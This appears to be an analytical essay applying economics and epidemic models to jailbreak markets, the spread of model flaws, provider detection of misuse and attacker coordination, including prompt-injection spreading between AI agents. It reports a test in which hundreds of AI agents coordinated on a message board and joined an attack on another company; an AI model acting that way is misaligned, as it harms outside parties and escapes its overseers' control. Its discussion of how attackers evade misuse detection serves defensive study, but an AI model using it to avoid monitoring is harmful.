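Much of the trade doesn't involve jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues describe an active resale market for ordinary chatbot accounts and for credit for OpenAI's services. Some customers have reached the limits on their own accounts and want a cheap premium one, while others ask for help getting around a ban. A criminal who wants help with ordinary code doesn't need a jailbreak, because the model will write it for anyone.

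Other sellers offer AI output, including one who in 2023 advertised fake nude pictures of any woman for a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues infer from the trade in such pictures that safeguards had made them hard enough to produce that people would pay someone else to do it. They suggest tracking prices over time to measure how well safeguards work, since a stronger safeguard should make the pictures more expensive. This measure would be imprecise, because prices also fall when more sellers enter the market and rise when more people want the pictures.

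Estimates of this market's size vary greatly with the counting method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses of "uncensored" models (models that don't refuse harmful requests), searched three underground forums for the models' names and collected 16,106 listings. Filtering and reading by hand left only 32 relevant listings, evidently because many of the names also had other meanings. Those listings mentioned 61 models in total. About 20 of the listings promoted an application. In the others, users explained how to run such a model at home for free, which must make it harder to sell one.

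Security companies also publish counts of this kind, and they sell protection against what they count. Hughes and colleagues warn that this gives the companies a reason to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. A company may well be the first to spot a new service, so its reports are useful as leads. But readers learn little from a count showing that mentions of criminal AI have doubled unless someone has read those mentions.

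### Buying without testing

A buyer can't judge the text of a jailbreak until he has seen it, and once he has seen it he has no reason to pay. A demonstration helps only a little, because the seller can forge a screenshot or show an answer the model would have given without the jailbreak. Even a genuine demonstration shows only that the jailbreak worked that day.

Access to a service is easier to try, but usually only after paying. The customer sees a text box and some answers, so he can hardly tell whether he has bought a specially trained criminal model or a free one with a new name. Sometimes the advertised service doesn't exist. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams, generally by people who pretended to resell access to Anthropic's Claude. Because the victims were trying to buy on a cybercrime forum, they could not easily complain to the police.

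Jailbreaks that don't work can drive working ones off the market. Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $100 to a buyer, and 30% of the jailbreaks on sale work. If the buyer can't tell which, he should pay no more than $30. An owner who could make $60 by using his working jailbreak himself will withdraw it rather than sell at that price. The share that works then falls below 30%, buyers offer even less, and more owners withdraw. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. The complaints and scams on the forums fit this pattern, though nobody has measured what share of the jailbreaks on sale work.

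Sellers in other markets solve the problem with guarantees, or with a reputation they don't want to lose. A guarantee from an anonymous seller means little. Reputation matters on cybercrime forums, but a seller whose product will stop working within a week or two has little time to earn one, and his customers will be angry when it stops working, even though that isn't his fault.

It is easier to tell whether a jailbreak works when it is shared freely than when it is sold privately. When someone posts a jailbreak on a forum, other members try it, and Shen and colleagues noticed that the comments were often about whether it worked. These comments give other members evidence that a buyer can't get from a private sale, but the AI provider can read them too.

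### The sharer's dilemma

Someone who writes a working jailbreak may gain admirers by sharing it, or money if they can find a buyer who trusts them. But each new user might repost it or attract the provider's attention, so sharing is likely to speed up the fix.

A simple calculation shows who will publish. Suppose that the jailbreak is worth v dollars a day to its author, and that if he keeps quiet it will stay secret for another S days. Once it is public it lasts for the same few days either way. Publishing now costs him the S days of secret use, so he gains by publishing if the reward R, in money or in the value he puts on admiration, satisfies

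R > vS.

Suppose S is 100 days. An author who earns $20 a day from the jailbreak should want more than $2,000 to publish it. Someone who uses it to make a chatbot swear, and values that at 50 cents a day, will publish it for anything worth more than $50, and praise from a large forum may be enough. On this reasoning, hobbyists will publish jailbreaks that criminals would keep secret.

How long a jailbreak stays secret depends on how many people know it. If each person other than the author has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it on any day, a secret shared with ten others will last about 100 days on average, and one shared with 100 others only about ten. In the 100-person case, an author who earns $20 a day from the jailbreak will publish it for anything over $200. He also has a reason to hurry because whoever posts first gets the admiration. A group that wants to keep a jailbreak secret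 therefore has to stay small, and as it grows, each member has less to lose by breaking the secret. The Discord users who asked one another not to repost were trying to delay a leak, with only good will to rely on.

A seller who offers access to a jailbroken model instead of the prompt itself limits how many people can leak the jailbreak, but customers' requests still reach the model's provider, which may notice hundreds of similar ones.

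Makers of conventional attack tools can earn money and then credit from the same tool. The forums that Hughes and colleagues studied are full of ready-made scripts, which their developers sell at first and give away once they become less effective. Someone who writes a jailbreak could do the same, selling it while it works and posting it for credit when it starts to fail. Many jailbreaks on public forums would then already be failing when they were posted.

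People who jailbreak models with published weights don't face this dilemma. Sharing a jailbreak doesn't hasten a fix, so they lose nothing by it, and even a small reward is enough reason to share. Forum users have shared jailbreaks of these models freely since hosted models became harder to attack.

The public can be better off when attackers keep a jailbreak secret. Suppose that a group of 30 keeps one to itself for 120 days, for a total of 3,600 attacker-days. If a member had posted it on the first day, and 2,000 people had used it for the week that the provider took to fix it, the total would have been 14,000. Publication would have led to a lower total only if the provider had fixed the flaw in less than two days. The comparison changes if the 30 are criminals and most of the 2,000 want something fairly harmless, such as making a chatbot swear.

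The dilemma also affects what outsiders can learn from public forums. Gasmi and colleagues scored their 198 prompts for potential harm, sophistication and popularity, and none scored above the middle of the scale. They infer that people who have severe jailbreaks keep them in private groups or criminal forums. That fits the calculation above, since people lose the most by giving away their most valuable jailbreaks. But the researchers didn't monitor any private groups, and they would have found the same result if severe jailbreaks were rare.

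## How word of a flaw spreads from one attacker to the next

Everyone who learns of a jailbreak can tell others about it, so the number of attackers may grow like an infection. If so, epidemic models can show how fast it grows and how many people will be using the flaw by the time the provider notices. Unlike people who catch a disease, though, people who hear of a jailbreak have to believe that it works and decide to use it before they become attackers, and both judgements depend partly on what other people say and do.

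### A basic contagion model

Suppose each active attacker tells new people about a flaw at a rate β per day and loses interest at a rate γ per day. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, an attacker stays active for ten days on average and recruits three others in that time. In general, each attacker recruits β/γ others. Word of the flaw dies out if this ratio is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1, because each generation of attackers is then larger than the one before.

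Once there are enough attackers for chance to average out, their number N grows by (β − γ)N per day, which gives

N(t) = N(0) × exp((β − γ)t).

At the rates above, the number of attackers grows from 5 to about 20 after 7 days and 82 after 14, doubling roughly every three and a half days. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of β or γ. Forum records show when a jailbreak reappears on another site, but not how many readers used it.

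While few people know of a flaw, whether word of it spreads depends a good deal on chance, since a lone discoverer may get bored before telling anyone. At these rates, word that starts with one attacker has a one in three chance (γ/β) of dying out, and the chance falls to about 1 in 243 if it starts with five.

Rediscovery can restart a chain that has died out. If β/γ is 0.5, each rediscovery produces two attackers on average, counting the discoverer, before word dies out again. So a provider that can't stop people from finding a flaw may still keep the number of attackers small if the flaw is hard to pass on. For example, a jailbreak that takes an hour of conversation probably has a lower β than one that anyone can copy and paste.

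### Detection through use

Each use of a flaw on a hosted model may alert the provider. Suppose each attacker-day (one attacker using the flaw for one day) has the same small chance ε of revealing the flaw. Then the expected number of attacker-days before detection is 1/ε, however fast word spreads, provided it doesn't die out first.

Each attacker-day works like a lottery ticket that wins with probability ε. The chance that the provider has still noticed nothing after A tickets is (1 − ε)^A. Adding up these chances for A = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average number of tickets needed for a win:

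1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

If ε is 0.001, attackers get 1,000 attacker-days on average. Ten attackers would use them up in 100 days, and 100 attackers would do so in ten. The leak calculation in the previous section worked the same way, with the secret's holders in place of the flaw's users.

Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, used this idea to study diseases that spread before anyone detects them. They measured time by the total number of days people had spent infectious, instead of by the calendar. Detections arrive at a constant rate per infectious day, and a faster epidemic accumulates those days more quickly without changing that rate.

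The speed does affect how many attackers are active when the provider finds out. At β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, attackers recruit 300 people over 1,000 attacker-days, while 100 lose interest. If there were 5 at the start, 205 are active at the end, which comes on about the nineteenth day. Suppose that the provider then needs 7 days to repair the flaw and word keeps spreading at the same rate. The extra attacker-days are

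205 × (exp(0.2 × 7) − 1) / 0.2 ≈ 3,130.

The total is about 4,130, and three-quarters of it comes after the provider knows about the flaw. The next table repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster spread, with γ still at 0.1.

| β per day | Days to reach 1,000 attacker-days | Attackers then active | Attacker-days during a 7-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 48 | 55 | 460 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 205 | 3,130 |
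| 0.5 | 11 | 405 | 15,640 |

The provider can reduce the total by noticing misuse more easily or by repairing the flaw faster. In the middle row, doubling ε cuts the total from 4,130 to about 2,100, and halving the repair time cuts it to about 2,040. When a flaw spreads faster, quicker repair helps more than better detection, because more of the harm happens during the repair.

These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. Trapman and Bootsma proved that, in a large population, the number of active cases at first detection follows a geometric distribution, in which small numbers are the most likely but very large ones are not rare. At β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, their formula gives an average of about 201 active attackers when word starts with one person. In one case in ten, 21 or fewer are active, and in another one in ten, more than 460 are. A provider that catches a flaw when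 only a dozen people are using it may therefore have good monitoring or may just have been lucky.

The provider also can't tell from this number how fast the flaw spread. Word could have reached two hundred attackers quickly if the flaw was conspicuous, or slowly if it was not. For diseases, Trapman and Bootsma suggest tracing contacts to date the first infection, or counting everyone who has ever caught the disease. Similarly, once a provider knows what to look for, it could search any logs it keeps for the earliest use of a jailbreak.

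### Where the detection result fails

The figure of 1/ε holds for any pattern of growth, with or without person-to-person contact, as long as each attacker-day carries the same risk. If someone posts a jailbreak on a busy forum and 2,000 people start using it at once, they reach 1,000 attacker-days in half a day. The figures of 205 attackers and 3,130 extra attacker-days depend on steady recruitment and a supply of interested people that never runs low. If only 300 people would ever want to use the flaw, recruitment slows well before the number of active attackers reaches 205.

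The risk of detection probably isn't the same for every attacker-day. A criminal who sends three carefully worded requests a day is harder to notice than a hobbyist who sends 300. If both use the same flaw, the hobbyist may alert the provider to it and so cut the criminal off. The risk may also rise with the number of people using the flaw at the same time, because 100 similar requests are easier to spot in one day than spread over 100 days. If so, a flaw that spreads fast would be detected after fewer attacker-days, and the constant-ε model would overstate the harm.

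If attackers suspect during the repair that the provider has noticed the flaw, some might stop using it and others might hurry to use it before it is fixed.

For a model that people run on their own computers, ε is close to zero, because the provider sees none of their requests. The expected number of attacker-days before the provider detects the flaw through use is then practically unlimited, so the provider has to learn of it another way, such as from a public post.

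### Information cascades

We have assumed so far that everyone who hears about a flaw believes it works. But many claims about jailbreaks are false or out of date, and a reader who can't tell which ones work will look at what others have done. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, and separately Abhijit Banerjee, explained how sensible people in this position can all end up copying a mistake.

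Suppose a jailbreak has an even chance of working. Readers come across it one after another, and each forms a quick private opinion that is right 70% of the time. Each then adopts the jailbreak or passes it over, and later readers see these choices but not the opinions behind them. A reader who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first reader acts on her own opinion. The second makes the same choice if his opinion agrees with it and tosses a coin if it doesn't. Suppose that both adopt the jailbreak. Their two choices together outweigh one contrary opinion, so the third reader adopts it whatever he thinks. The fourth knows this and learns nothing from the third reader's choice, so she is in the same position and adopts it too. Everyone after her does the same, which is called an information cascade. If the first two readers make different choices, the choices cancel out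 and the third reader is in the same position as the first.

Now suppose that the jailbreak doesn't work. The chance that the first two readers both adopt it is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195.

The chance that both pass it over is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases, the next two readers face the same odds. The probability that a cascade is wrong is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. If undecided readers followed their own opinions instead of tossing a coin, it would be about 16%.

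By contrast, if a hundred readers pooled their private opinions and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Together, the forum's readers have more than enough information to get the answer right, but they don't share most of it, so two hundred comments praising a jailbreak may contain no more evidence than the first two.

The same thing can happen to a jailbreak that works. If the first two readers wrongly dismiss it, everyone else will too, and a forum may ignore it for months. In the contagion model, its β is then very low for reasons unrelated to the flaw's quality. A false jailbreak that everyone praises can have a high β but adds no attacker-days, since nobody can use it.

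### When attackers test a claim themselves

Attackers can escape a cascade by trying the jailbreak. Testing is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent. Let q be the chance that the jailbreak works, k the cost of relying on one that doesn't, and c the cost of a test that settles the matter. A reader who would otherwise adopt the jailbreak should test it if

c < (1 − q)k.

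After two people have adopted a jailbreak, a reader without an opinion of his own should put q, the chance that it works, at about 75%. If relying on a dead jailbreak would waste $100 worth of his time, he should pay up to $25 to test it first. Testing a jailbreak on a free chatbot takes a minute or two, so most false claims about jailbreaks for such chatbots should not last long.

One test often can't show whether a jailbreak works, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose that a working jailbreak succeeds in 40% of attempts, that one that doesn't work never succeeds, and that the reader starts out 75% sure that the jailbreak works. One failure lowers that estimate only to about 64%, and five in a row lower it to 19%. An apparent success can also mislead, because a chatbot may give an answer that looks forbidden but is wrong. Someone who asked for computer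 code because he can't write any may not notice that the code is useless.

Testing is also riskier if the provider suspends accounts that attempt jailbreaks, and it costs money if people have to buy the product to try it. Cascades should therefore last longest in markets for paid services and for attacks on closely monitored models.

Testing a claim doesn't end a cascade unless the tester shares the result. The public report need not be very strong evidence. Suppose readers think a jailbreak has a 75% chance of working, and then a tester posts that it no longer works. If they consider his report 90% reliable, their estimate falls to about 25%, and new readers stop adopting the jailbreak. Bikhchandani and his co-authors emphasised this fragility. A cascade can look like overwhelming agreement and still collapse when a little new evidence appears, because it rests on so little evidence.

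Testing a working jailbreak also increases the chance that the provider detects it. If 500 doubters each spend an attacker-day trying it, and each attacker-day has a 0.001 chance (ε) of alerting the provider, there is a 39% chance that they alert the provider. A jailbreak will therefore last longer if people trust it without testing it.

### Imitation and several stable levels of exploitation

People copy what others do for a living as well as what others believe. Someone who sees an acquaintance make money from jailbreaks may start doing it too, and may stop when he sees acquaintances lose their accounts. *The evolutionary game of pressure (or interference), resistance and collaboration* (2014), by the mathematician Kolokoltsov, models this kind of imitation in a large population under pressure from one powerful player, such as a tax inspector. In the model, two people meet at random and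 compare how well they are doing. The one doing worse may switch to the other's strategy, with a probability proportional to the gap between them.

Suppose that people have two strategies, to exploit flaws or to hold back, and let x be the share who exploit them. Kolokoltsov's equation then reduces to

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[E(x) − H(x)],

where κ is the rate at which people meet and compare notes, E(x) is the payoff from exploiting flaws, and H(x) is the payoff from holding back. The share rises when exploitation pays better and falls when it pays worse. It stops changing when everyone has the same strategy or when the two pay equally well.

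Both payoffs may depend on x. Exploiting flaws becomes safer once there are too many cases for the provider's staff to pursue. But when nearly everybody exploits flaws, the provider may tighten its safeguards so much that it is no longer worth the effort. The following invented numbers illustrate both effects.

| Share who exploit flaws | Daily payoff compared with holding back | Direction of change |
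|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$7 | Falls |
| 30% | $0 | None, but unstable |
| 50% | +$3 | Rises |
| 80% | $0 | None, and stable |
| 90% | −$3 | Falls |

This population has two stable levels of exploitation, 0% and 80%. A share that starts just below 30% falls to 0%, and one that starts just above 30% rises to 80%. Two forums with identical members, the same provider and the same penalties could therefore settle at very different levels because one started with a few more enthusiasts.

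A temporary crackdown would then have a lasting effect only if it were large enough. If the provider suspends accounts until the share drops from 80% to 35%, and then relaxes, the share climbs back to 80%. If it continues until the share reaches 25%, imitation keeps lowering the share even after the suspensions stop. Extra spending on enforcement could therefore look useless until it is enough to push the share that low.

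In *Mean field game model of corruption*, Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev (2015) found two stable equilibria for some parameter values of a model related to Kolokoltsov's general one, for which he did not analyse stability. In a mean-field model, each person responds to the population as a whole instead of to particular individuals. The people in this model are officials who can be honest, corrupt or, after being caught, temporarily in a badly paid job. They work out which behaviour pays best instead of purely imitating others, but corrupt colleagues also draw some honest officials into corruption. The more honest officials there are, the more corrupt ones they help to catch.

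Suppose corruption brings an official an extra $10,000 a year. An official who gets caught pays a $10,000 fine and spends an average of one year in a job that pays $10,000 less. Under Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev's formula, corruption pays only if the rate of getting caught is below 0.5 a year. If government inspectors contribute 0.2 to that rate and a fully honest workforce would add another 0.6, honesty pays only when more than half of the officials are honest. Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev point out that similar government policies can therefore lead to very different results, depending on how many officials were corrupt at the start or even on small random events. Without the influence of colleagues, there is only one equilibrium.

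On a jailbreak forum, suspended accounts would correspond to the badly paid job, and members who report jailbreaks to the provider would correspond to honest colleagues. This is only an analogy, and it depends on members being willing to report one another.

Potential victims can also settle into a bad equilibrium. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan (2015), in *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security*, modelled computer owners who decide whether to pay for protection against a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The model may have up to four stable equilibria if owners can act on their decisions quickly, but it has at most two if protection helps prevent infection without speeding up recovery.

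The two-equilibrium case can arise when protection blocks the criminals' direct attacks much better than it blocks infection from other computers. When infection is widespread, protection makes little difference, so nobody pays for it and infection stays widespread. When infection is less common, protection prevents a larger share of it, so owners of clean computers pay for it and infection stays lower. At certain prices, a small price change could eliminate one of the equilibria and alter what nearly everyone does. Companies deciding whether to install a corrected version of an open model could face a similar choice if malicious content reached them partly through one another's systems.

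The owners in this model make their own calculations rather than copy their neighbours. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan suggest adding a group who do copy, but leave that for later work.

Nobody has measured the payoffs that would show whether any real group of attackers has more than one stable level. The imitation model also assumes people can see how well others are really doing, but forum members mostly see boasts, which make exploitation look more profitable than it is. A population takes time to settle, so these models suit jailbreaking as a habit better than a single flaw in a hosted model, which may be gone within a week.

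### Infection among AI agents

Malicious inputs can also spread between AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, when the agents exchange messages and keep records of them. An agent that receives a malicious input may pass it to another agent, which stores it and passes it on again, without any further action by the attacker. The receiving agent is a victim of the attack, unlike a person who hears about a jailbreak and decides whether to exploit it.

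Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, describe this process with an equation much like the one for human attackers. In each round, the agents form random pairs in which one asks a question and the other answers. Let a be the chance that a clean agent becomes infected when it meets an infected one, and let c be the chance that an infected agent recovers during the round. If p is the share of agents infected now, the expected share after the next round is

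p + ½ap(1 − p) − cp.

The ½ fits the way in which the agents interact, since the input passes from the agent that asks to the agent that answers, and each agent asks in half of the rounds. When p is small, every infected agent infects about a/2 others per round, so the infection grows if

a > 2c.

This is the condition β/γ > 1 again, with a/2 in place of β and c in place of γ. If a is 0.8 and c is 0.1, for example, the infected share at first grows by about 30% per round. Ma and colleagues state that the share rises steadily whenever the condition holds. Their equation implies that it stops rising at 1 − 2c/a, or 75% in this example, because infected agents eventually meet few clean ones. To stop the growth without changing a, a defender would have to raise the recovery chance from 0.1 to at least 0.4.

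Agents can complete many rounds in the time a person takes to read a forum post, so a growth rate per round is little guide to speed without knowing how long a round lasts. Attacker-days are a poor measure of harm. An attacker who infects 1,000 agents adds only one attacker-day per day, so it would make more sense to count the infected agents and the hours they stay infected.

AI agents can also share knowledge. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged findings on an improvised message board during a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Most of the agents on the board joined within a day. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) argues that this pattern, which resembles contagion, came from a handful of agents posting discoveries that made an attack seem more worthwhile. In his account, each discovery persuaded agents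 that were already close to attacking, without any encouragement from the others. The model covers a single incident and doesn't explain when the discoveries came. But if Graber is right, anyone who estimated β from the number of agents joining each hour would have measured the effect of a few public posts and mistaken it for recruitment.

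## When uncertain attackers act together

An attacker who is sure that a flaw works may still hesitate to use it, because his risk depends on how many others use it too. When attackers act at about the same time, each has to predict what the others will do, because he can't see their choices first, as an imitator can.

### When company helps an attacker

An attacker can benefit in several ways when others attack at the same time. A team that can investigate 50 accounts will catch all of 50 attackers but only a tenth of 500. When many accounts send similar requests, the provider finds it harder to tell a determined criminal from curious users. Attackers can also divide up the work. If 50 people each try 20 different versions of a prompt, they test 1,000 in total. But wider use of a flaw also leads to an earlier fix.

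A small model can weigh the overloaded team against the faster fix. Suppose that n attackers each earn g dollars a day from a flaw. As in the previous section, each attacker-day has a chance ε of revealing the flaw, so the provider notices after about 1/(εn) days and needs another R days to repair it. The provider then suspends K of the attackers, which costs each of them P dollars. If n is at least K, an attacker's expected profit is

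g × (1/(εn) + R) − PK/n = gR + (g/ε − PK)/n.

If g/ε is larger than PK, profit falls as n grows, so attacks are strategic substitutes. If PK is larger, profit rises with n, so attacks are strategic complements. The table uses invented numbers: $10 a day, a detection chance of 0.001, a 7-day repair and 50 suspensions.

| Attackers | Profit each, $100 penalty | Profit each, $400 penalty |
|---|---|---|
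| 50 | $170 | −$130 |
| 100 | $120 | −$30 |
| 200 | $95 | $20 |
| 500 | $80 | $50 |

A harsher penalty can therefore turn attacks from substitutes into complements if the provider doesn't also hire more staff. Attackers worry mainly about how long the flaw will last when suspensions are mild, but severe suspensions make them want many others to attack too, so that the risk is shared.

Suppose 500 people could use the flaw and the penalty is $400. A group of 30 attackers would make a small profit, because it could use the flaw for about a month before the provider noticed. If between 31 and 142 people attack, every attacker loses money. If all 500 attack, each makes $50. The number of attackers could therefore settle at 30 or 500, depending on how many people are expected to attack.

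Substitutes don't create this problem. If the penalty is $100 and each attacker also has to spend $90 on fees, about 250 people will attack. With fewer attackers, others would gain by joining, and with more, some would lose money and leave. A rumour that thousands are about to attack would put an attacker off. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (Harrison and Jara-Moroni, 2020) applies the methods described below to such games, but most of the theory concerns complements.

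The provider's staff can become overloaded only if they have to handle suspected misuse case by case. A classifier that blocks a jailbreak automatically can block ten thousand requests as easily as ten, and no staff monitor a model that people run on their own computers. Coordination among attackers therefore matters most where a provider relies on human reviewers, and many jailbreaks may never lead to such coordination.

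### When everyone knows the provider's capacity

Economists developed the standard theory of this problem for currency crises, in which a central bank gives up a fixed exchange rate if enough speculators sell the currency. They have since applied it to bank runs and revolutions. For AI flaws, let θ be the provider's capacity to respond, measured as a share of all potential attackers. An attack succeeds if the share who take part is at least θ. If θ is 0.6, for example, the provider's staff lose control once 60% of potential attackers use the flaw at the same time.

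Each attacker pays a cost c to take part and receives 1 if the attack succeeds, so he nets 1 − c after a success and −c after a failure. He gets 0 if he stays out. If c is 0.2, he should attack whenever he thinks the chance of success is at least 20%. This game leaves out the faster fix and treats success as all or nothing, so it describes only the case in which complements dominate.

If everyone knows θ, there are three cases. When θ is 0 or less, even a lone attacker succeeds, so everyone attacks. When θ is above 1, the provider could cope with all of them attacking at once, so nobody attacks. When θ is between 0 and 1, "all attack" and "none attack" are both equilibria. An attacker who expects everyone else to attack joins in, because he would gain 0.8. One who expects the others to stay out does the same, because he would lose 0.2 by attacking alone.

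The attackers all prefer the first outcome, but nothing in the game ensures that they reach it. In the second outcome, a provider with a capacity of 0.05 is as safe as one with a capacity of 0.95. Because the theory allows both outcomes, it gives the provider little guidance on how many reviewers to hire.

### Why private signals leave one cutoff

In practice, attackers don't know the provider's capacity. One may have had an account suspended within an hour, while another has broken the rules for months without trouble. In a global game, each player receives a private signal equal to the true θ plus a random error. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), a survey of the theory, explains why this small change can leave a single equilibrium.

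Suppose first that attackers know almost nothing about θ before they see their signals. Each then attacks if his signal is below a cutoff, because a low signal suggests a weak provider. The attack succeeds if θ is below a threshold θ*.

We can find θ* by considering an attacker whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. She had no idea of θ before she got the signal, so she thinks her signal is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among everyone's. Everyone with a lower signal attacks, so she thinks the share of people who attack is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

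When θ is exactly θ*, a share θ* of the attackers take part, which is just enough to succeed. When θ is lower, signals are lower too and more people attack. So the attack succeeds whenever the share taking part is at least θ*, and she puts the chance of that at 1 − θ*. At the cutoff, she must be indifferent between attacking and staying out, which means that this chance equals c. Therefore

1 − θ* = c, or θ* = 1 − c.

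If c is 0.2, attacks succeed against any provider with a capacity below 0.8 and fail against any provider with a capacity above it.

This derivation assumes that attackers use a cutoff. Morris and Shin show that they have no other sensible strategy, by ruling out choices from both ends of the scale. Suppose c is 0.2 and the signal errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker with a signal below 0.08 thinks there is at least a 20% chance that θ is zero or less, so he attacks even if he expects to be alone. If his signal is above 1.08, he thinks the chance that θ is 1 or less is under 20%, so he stays out even if he expects everyone else to attack.

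All the attackers can work this out. Someone with a signal of 0.2 knows that people with signals below 0.08 are certain to attack, and that there may be enough of them to overwhelm a weak provider. He therefore attacks too, as does everyone else with a signal below 0.26. At the other end, people with signals just under 1.08 know that those above 1.08 won't attack, so they don't attack either. Each round of this reasoning settles what people with a wider range of signals will do.

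| Round of reasoning | Attack if the signal is below | Stay out if the signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Limit | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The two columns are equal at 0.88. This cutoff for signals is a little higher than the 0.8 threshold for θ because attackers need only a 20% chance of success, and someone with a signal of 0.88 thinks there is a 20% chance that θ is below that threshold.

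The argument works however small the errors are, as long as they exist. Suppose that θ is 0.5 and every attacker knows it is between 0.45 and 0.55. None of them believes that the provider is helpless or invincible. But each thinks another attacker may have a slightly lower estimate, and that this attacker may think the same about someone else, and so on until the chain reaches someone who would attack alone. A similar chain of higher estimates reaches someone who would not attack even if everyone else did. When θ is known, there are no such chains, so both equilibria survive.

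People can reach nearly the same answer with a shortcut that Morris and Shin describe. Each person estimates θ from their own signal, assumes that the share of others who attack is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and does whatever is best under those assumptions. In this example, the shortcut gives a cutoff of 0.80 instead of 0.88, and the gap shrinks as the signals become more accurate.

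A provider can do more to protect itself here than in the game with a known θ. It can move to the safe side of the threshold by increasing its capacity or by raising c, the cost of taking part. A provider with a capacity of 0.6 is safe if c is more than 0.4. When signals are accurate, a small change in θ near the threshold causes a large change in participation. If the signals' standard deviation is 0.01 and c is 0.2, then 99.8% of potential attackers take part when θ is 0.78, but only 1.5% do when it is 0.83. An outsider who saw participation fall this much might look for a large change in the provider's defences when there had been only a small one.

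Some people will use a jailbreak whatever they think of the provider's capacity. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add such committed attackers to a similar game about protest against a government. If they make up a share α of the crowd, the threshold rises to

θ* = 1 − c(1 − α).

If α is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.84 when c is 0.2, and from 0.5 to 0.6 when c is 0.5. The other attackers raise their cutoff for signals by the same amount, because they can count on some others to attack too. A crowd of hobbyists who would jailbreak a chatbot for fun could therefore encourage people who are more careful to join in.

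This analysis depends on attacks being complements, meaning that each attacker gains more when others attack too. Morris and Shin point out that if extra attackers instead reduce the gain from attacking when the provider's capacity is near the threshold, the cutoff is no longer an equilibrium for some patterns of error. A provider could create this situation by speeding up its fix as misuse grows.

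### How public news coordinates attackers

Attackers usually have some information in common, such as a newspaper report on the size of the provider's safety team. This public information gives all of them the same starting estimate of θ, which each then adjusts using his own signal. To compare the two kinds of information, economists use precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. Let τ be the precision of the public information and β the precision of each private signal. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, state the condition for a single cutoff as

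τ < √(2πβ).

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) gives a condition that is equivalent except in the borderline case, and shows that there is only one equilibrium of any kind when it holds. When it fails, there are several equilibria for some values of the attack cost and the public estimate.

Suppose τ is 4, a standard deviation of 0.5. If β is 1, √(2πβ) is about 2.5 and the condition fails. If β is 4, it is about 5.0 and the condition holds. Better private information can therefore restore a single outcome, but because of the square root, β must quadruple to offset a doubling of τ.

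In the first case, if c is 0.2 and the public estimate of θ is 0.97, there are three equilibria, in which attacks succeed against capacities below about 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97 respectively. The middle one is unstable, because a slight increase in boldness would encourage more of it. A provider with a capacity of 0.4 is safe in the first equilibrium and loses in the other two. If β rises to 4 and nothing else changes, only one equilibrium remains, with a threshold of about 0.81. Even when β is 1, several equilibria exist at this cost only if the public estimate is between about 0.88 and 1.06. Outside that range, the public information makes either attack or restraint so attractive that only one equilibrium is possible.

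This is because public information makes attackers more predictable to each other. Attackers who rely mostly on their own signals can't be sure what others believe, and the chains of reasoning described above depend on that doubt. If they rely mostly on the same newspaper report, they have nearly the same beliefs and know it, so the game comes closer to the one in which everyone knows θ.

Public news can also have a large effect when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose that private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1, public information has one of 0.25, and c is 0.2. With a public estimate of 0.9, attackers take part if their signals are below 0.811. News of layoffs among the provider's reviewers then lowers the estimate to 0.8. If only one attacker heard the news, he would raise his cutoff to 0.827. If everyone hears it and knows that the others have too, the cutoff rises to 0.926.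 The news contains the same information about the provider in both cases, but the second change is about seven times as large because each attacker also changes what he expects the others to do.

Morris and Shin use this reasoning to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers say things that everybody already knew. The same could happen on a jailbreak forum. Most members may privately suspect that a provider is too busy to suspend anyone, but when someone says so in a prominent post, each member learns that the others have read it too. A provider could have the same effect by announcing that it is struggling with a wave of misuse. If it announced mass suspensions instead, attackers could coordinate on staying out.

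Both sides may try to influence what attackers believe. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's game, a government can spend money to make itself look strong, and an opposition leader can spend money to make the government look weak. Neither spends when the government is so strong or so weak that the result is clear. When the government is on the brink of collapse, only the opposition leader spends.

The government shows restraint because the model assumes that the value of survival is the amount by which its strength exceeds the attack. A government that barely survives therefore gains almost nothing, whereas an AI provider would probably place a high value on avoiding a collapse of its safeguards, even by a narrow margin. The model also assumes that people take what they hear at face value, which is a risky assumption for members of a cybercrime forum.

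### Attackers who compare notes

The simple cutoff depends on attackers keeping their signals private, but forum members often tell one another how quickly their accounts were suspended. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which each player also receives an imperfect version of everyone else's signal. It proves that this game has no equilibrium in which each player decides by comparing their best estimate of θ with a cutoff.

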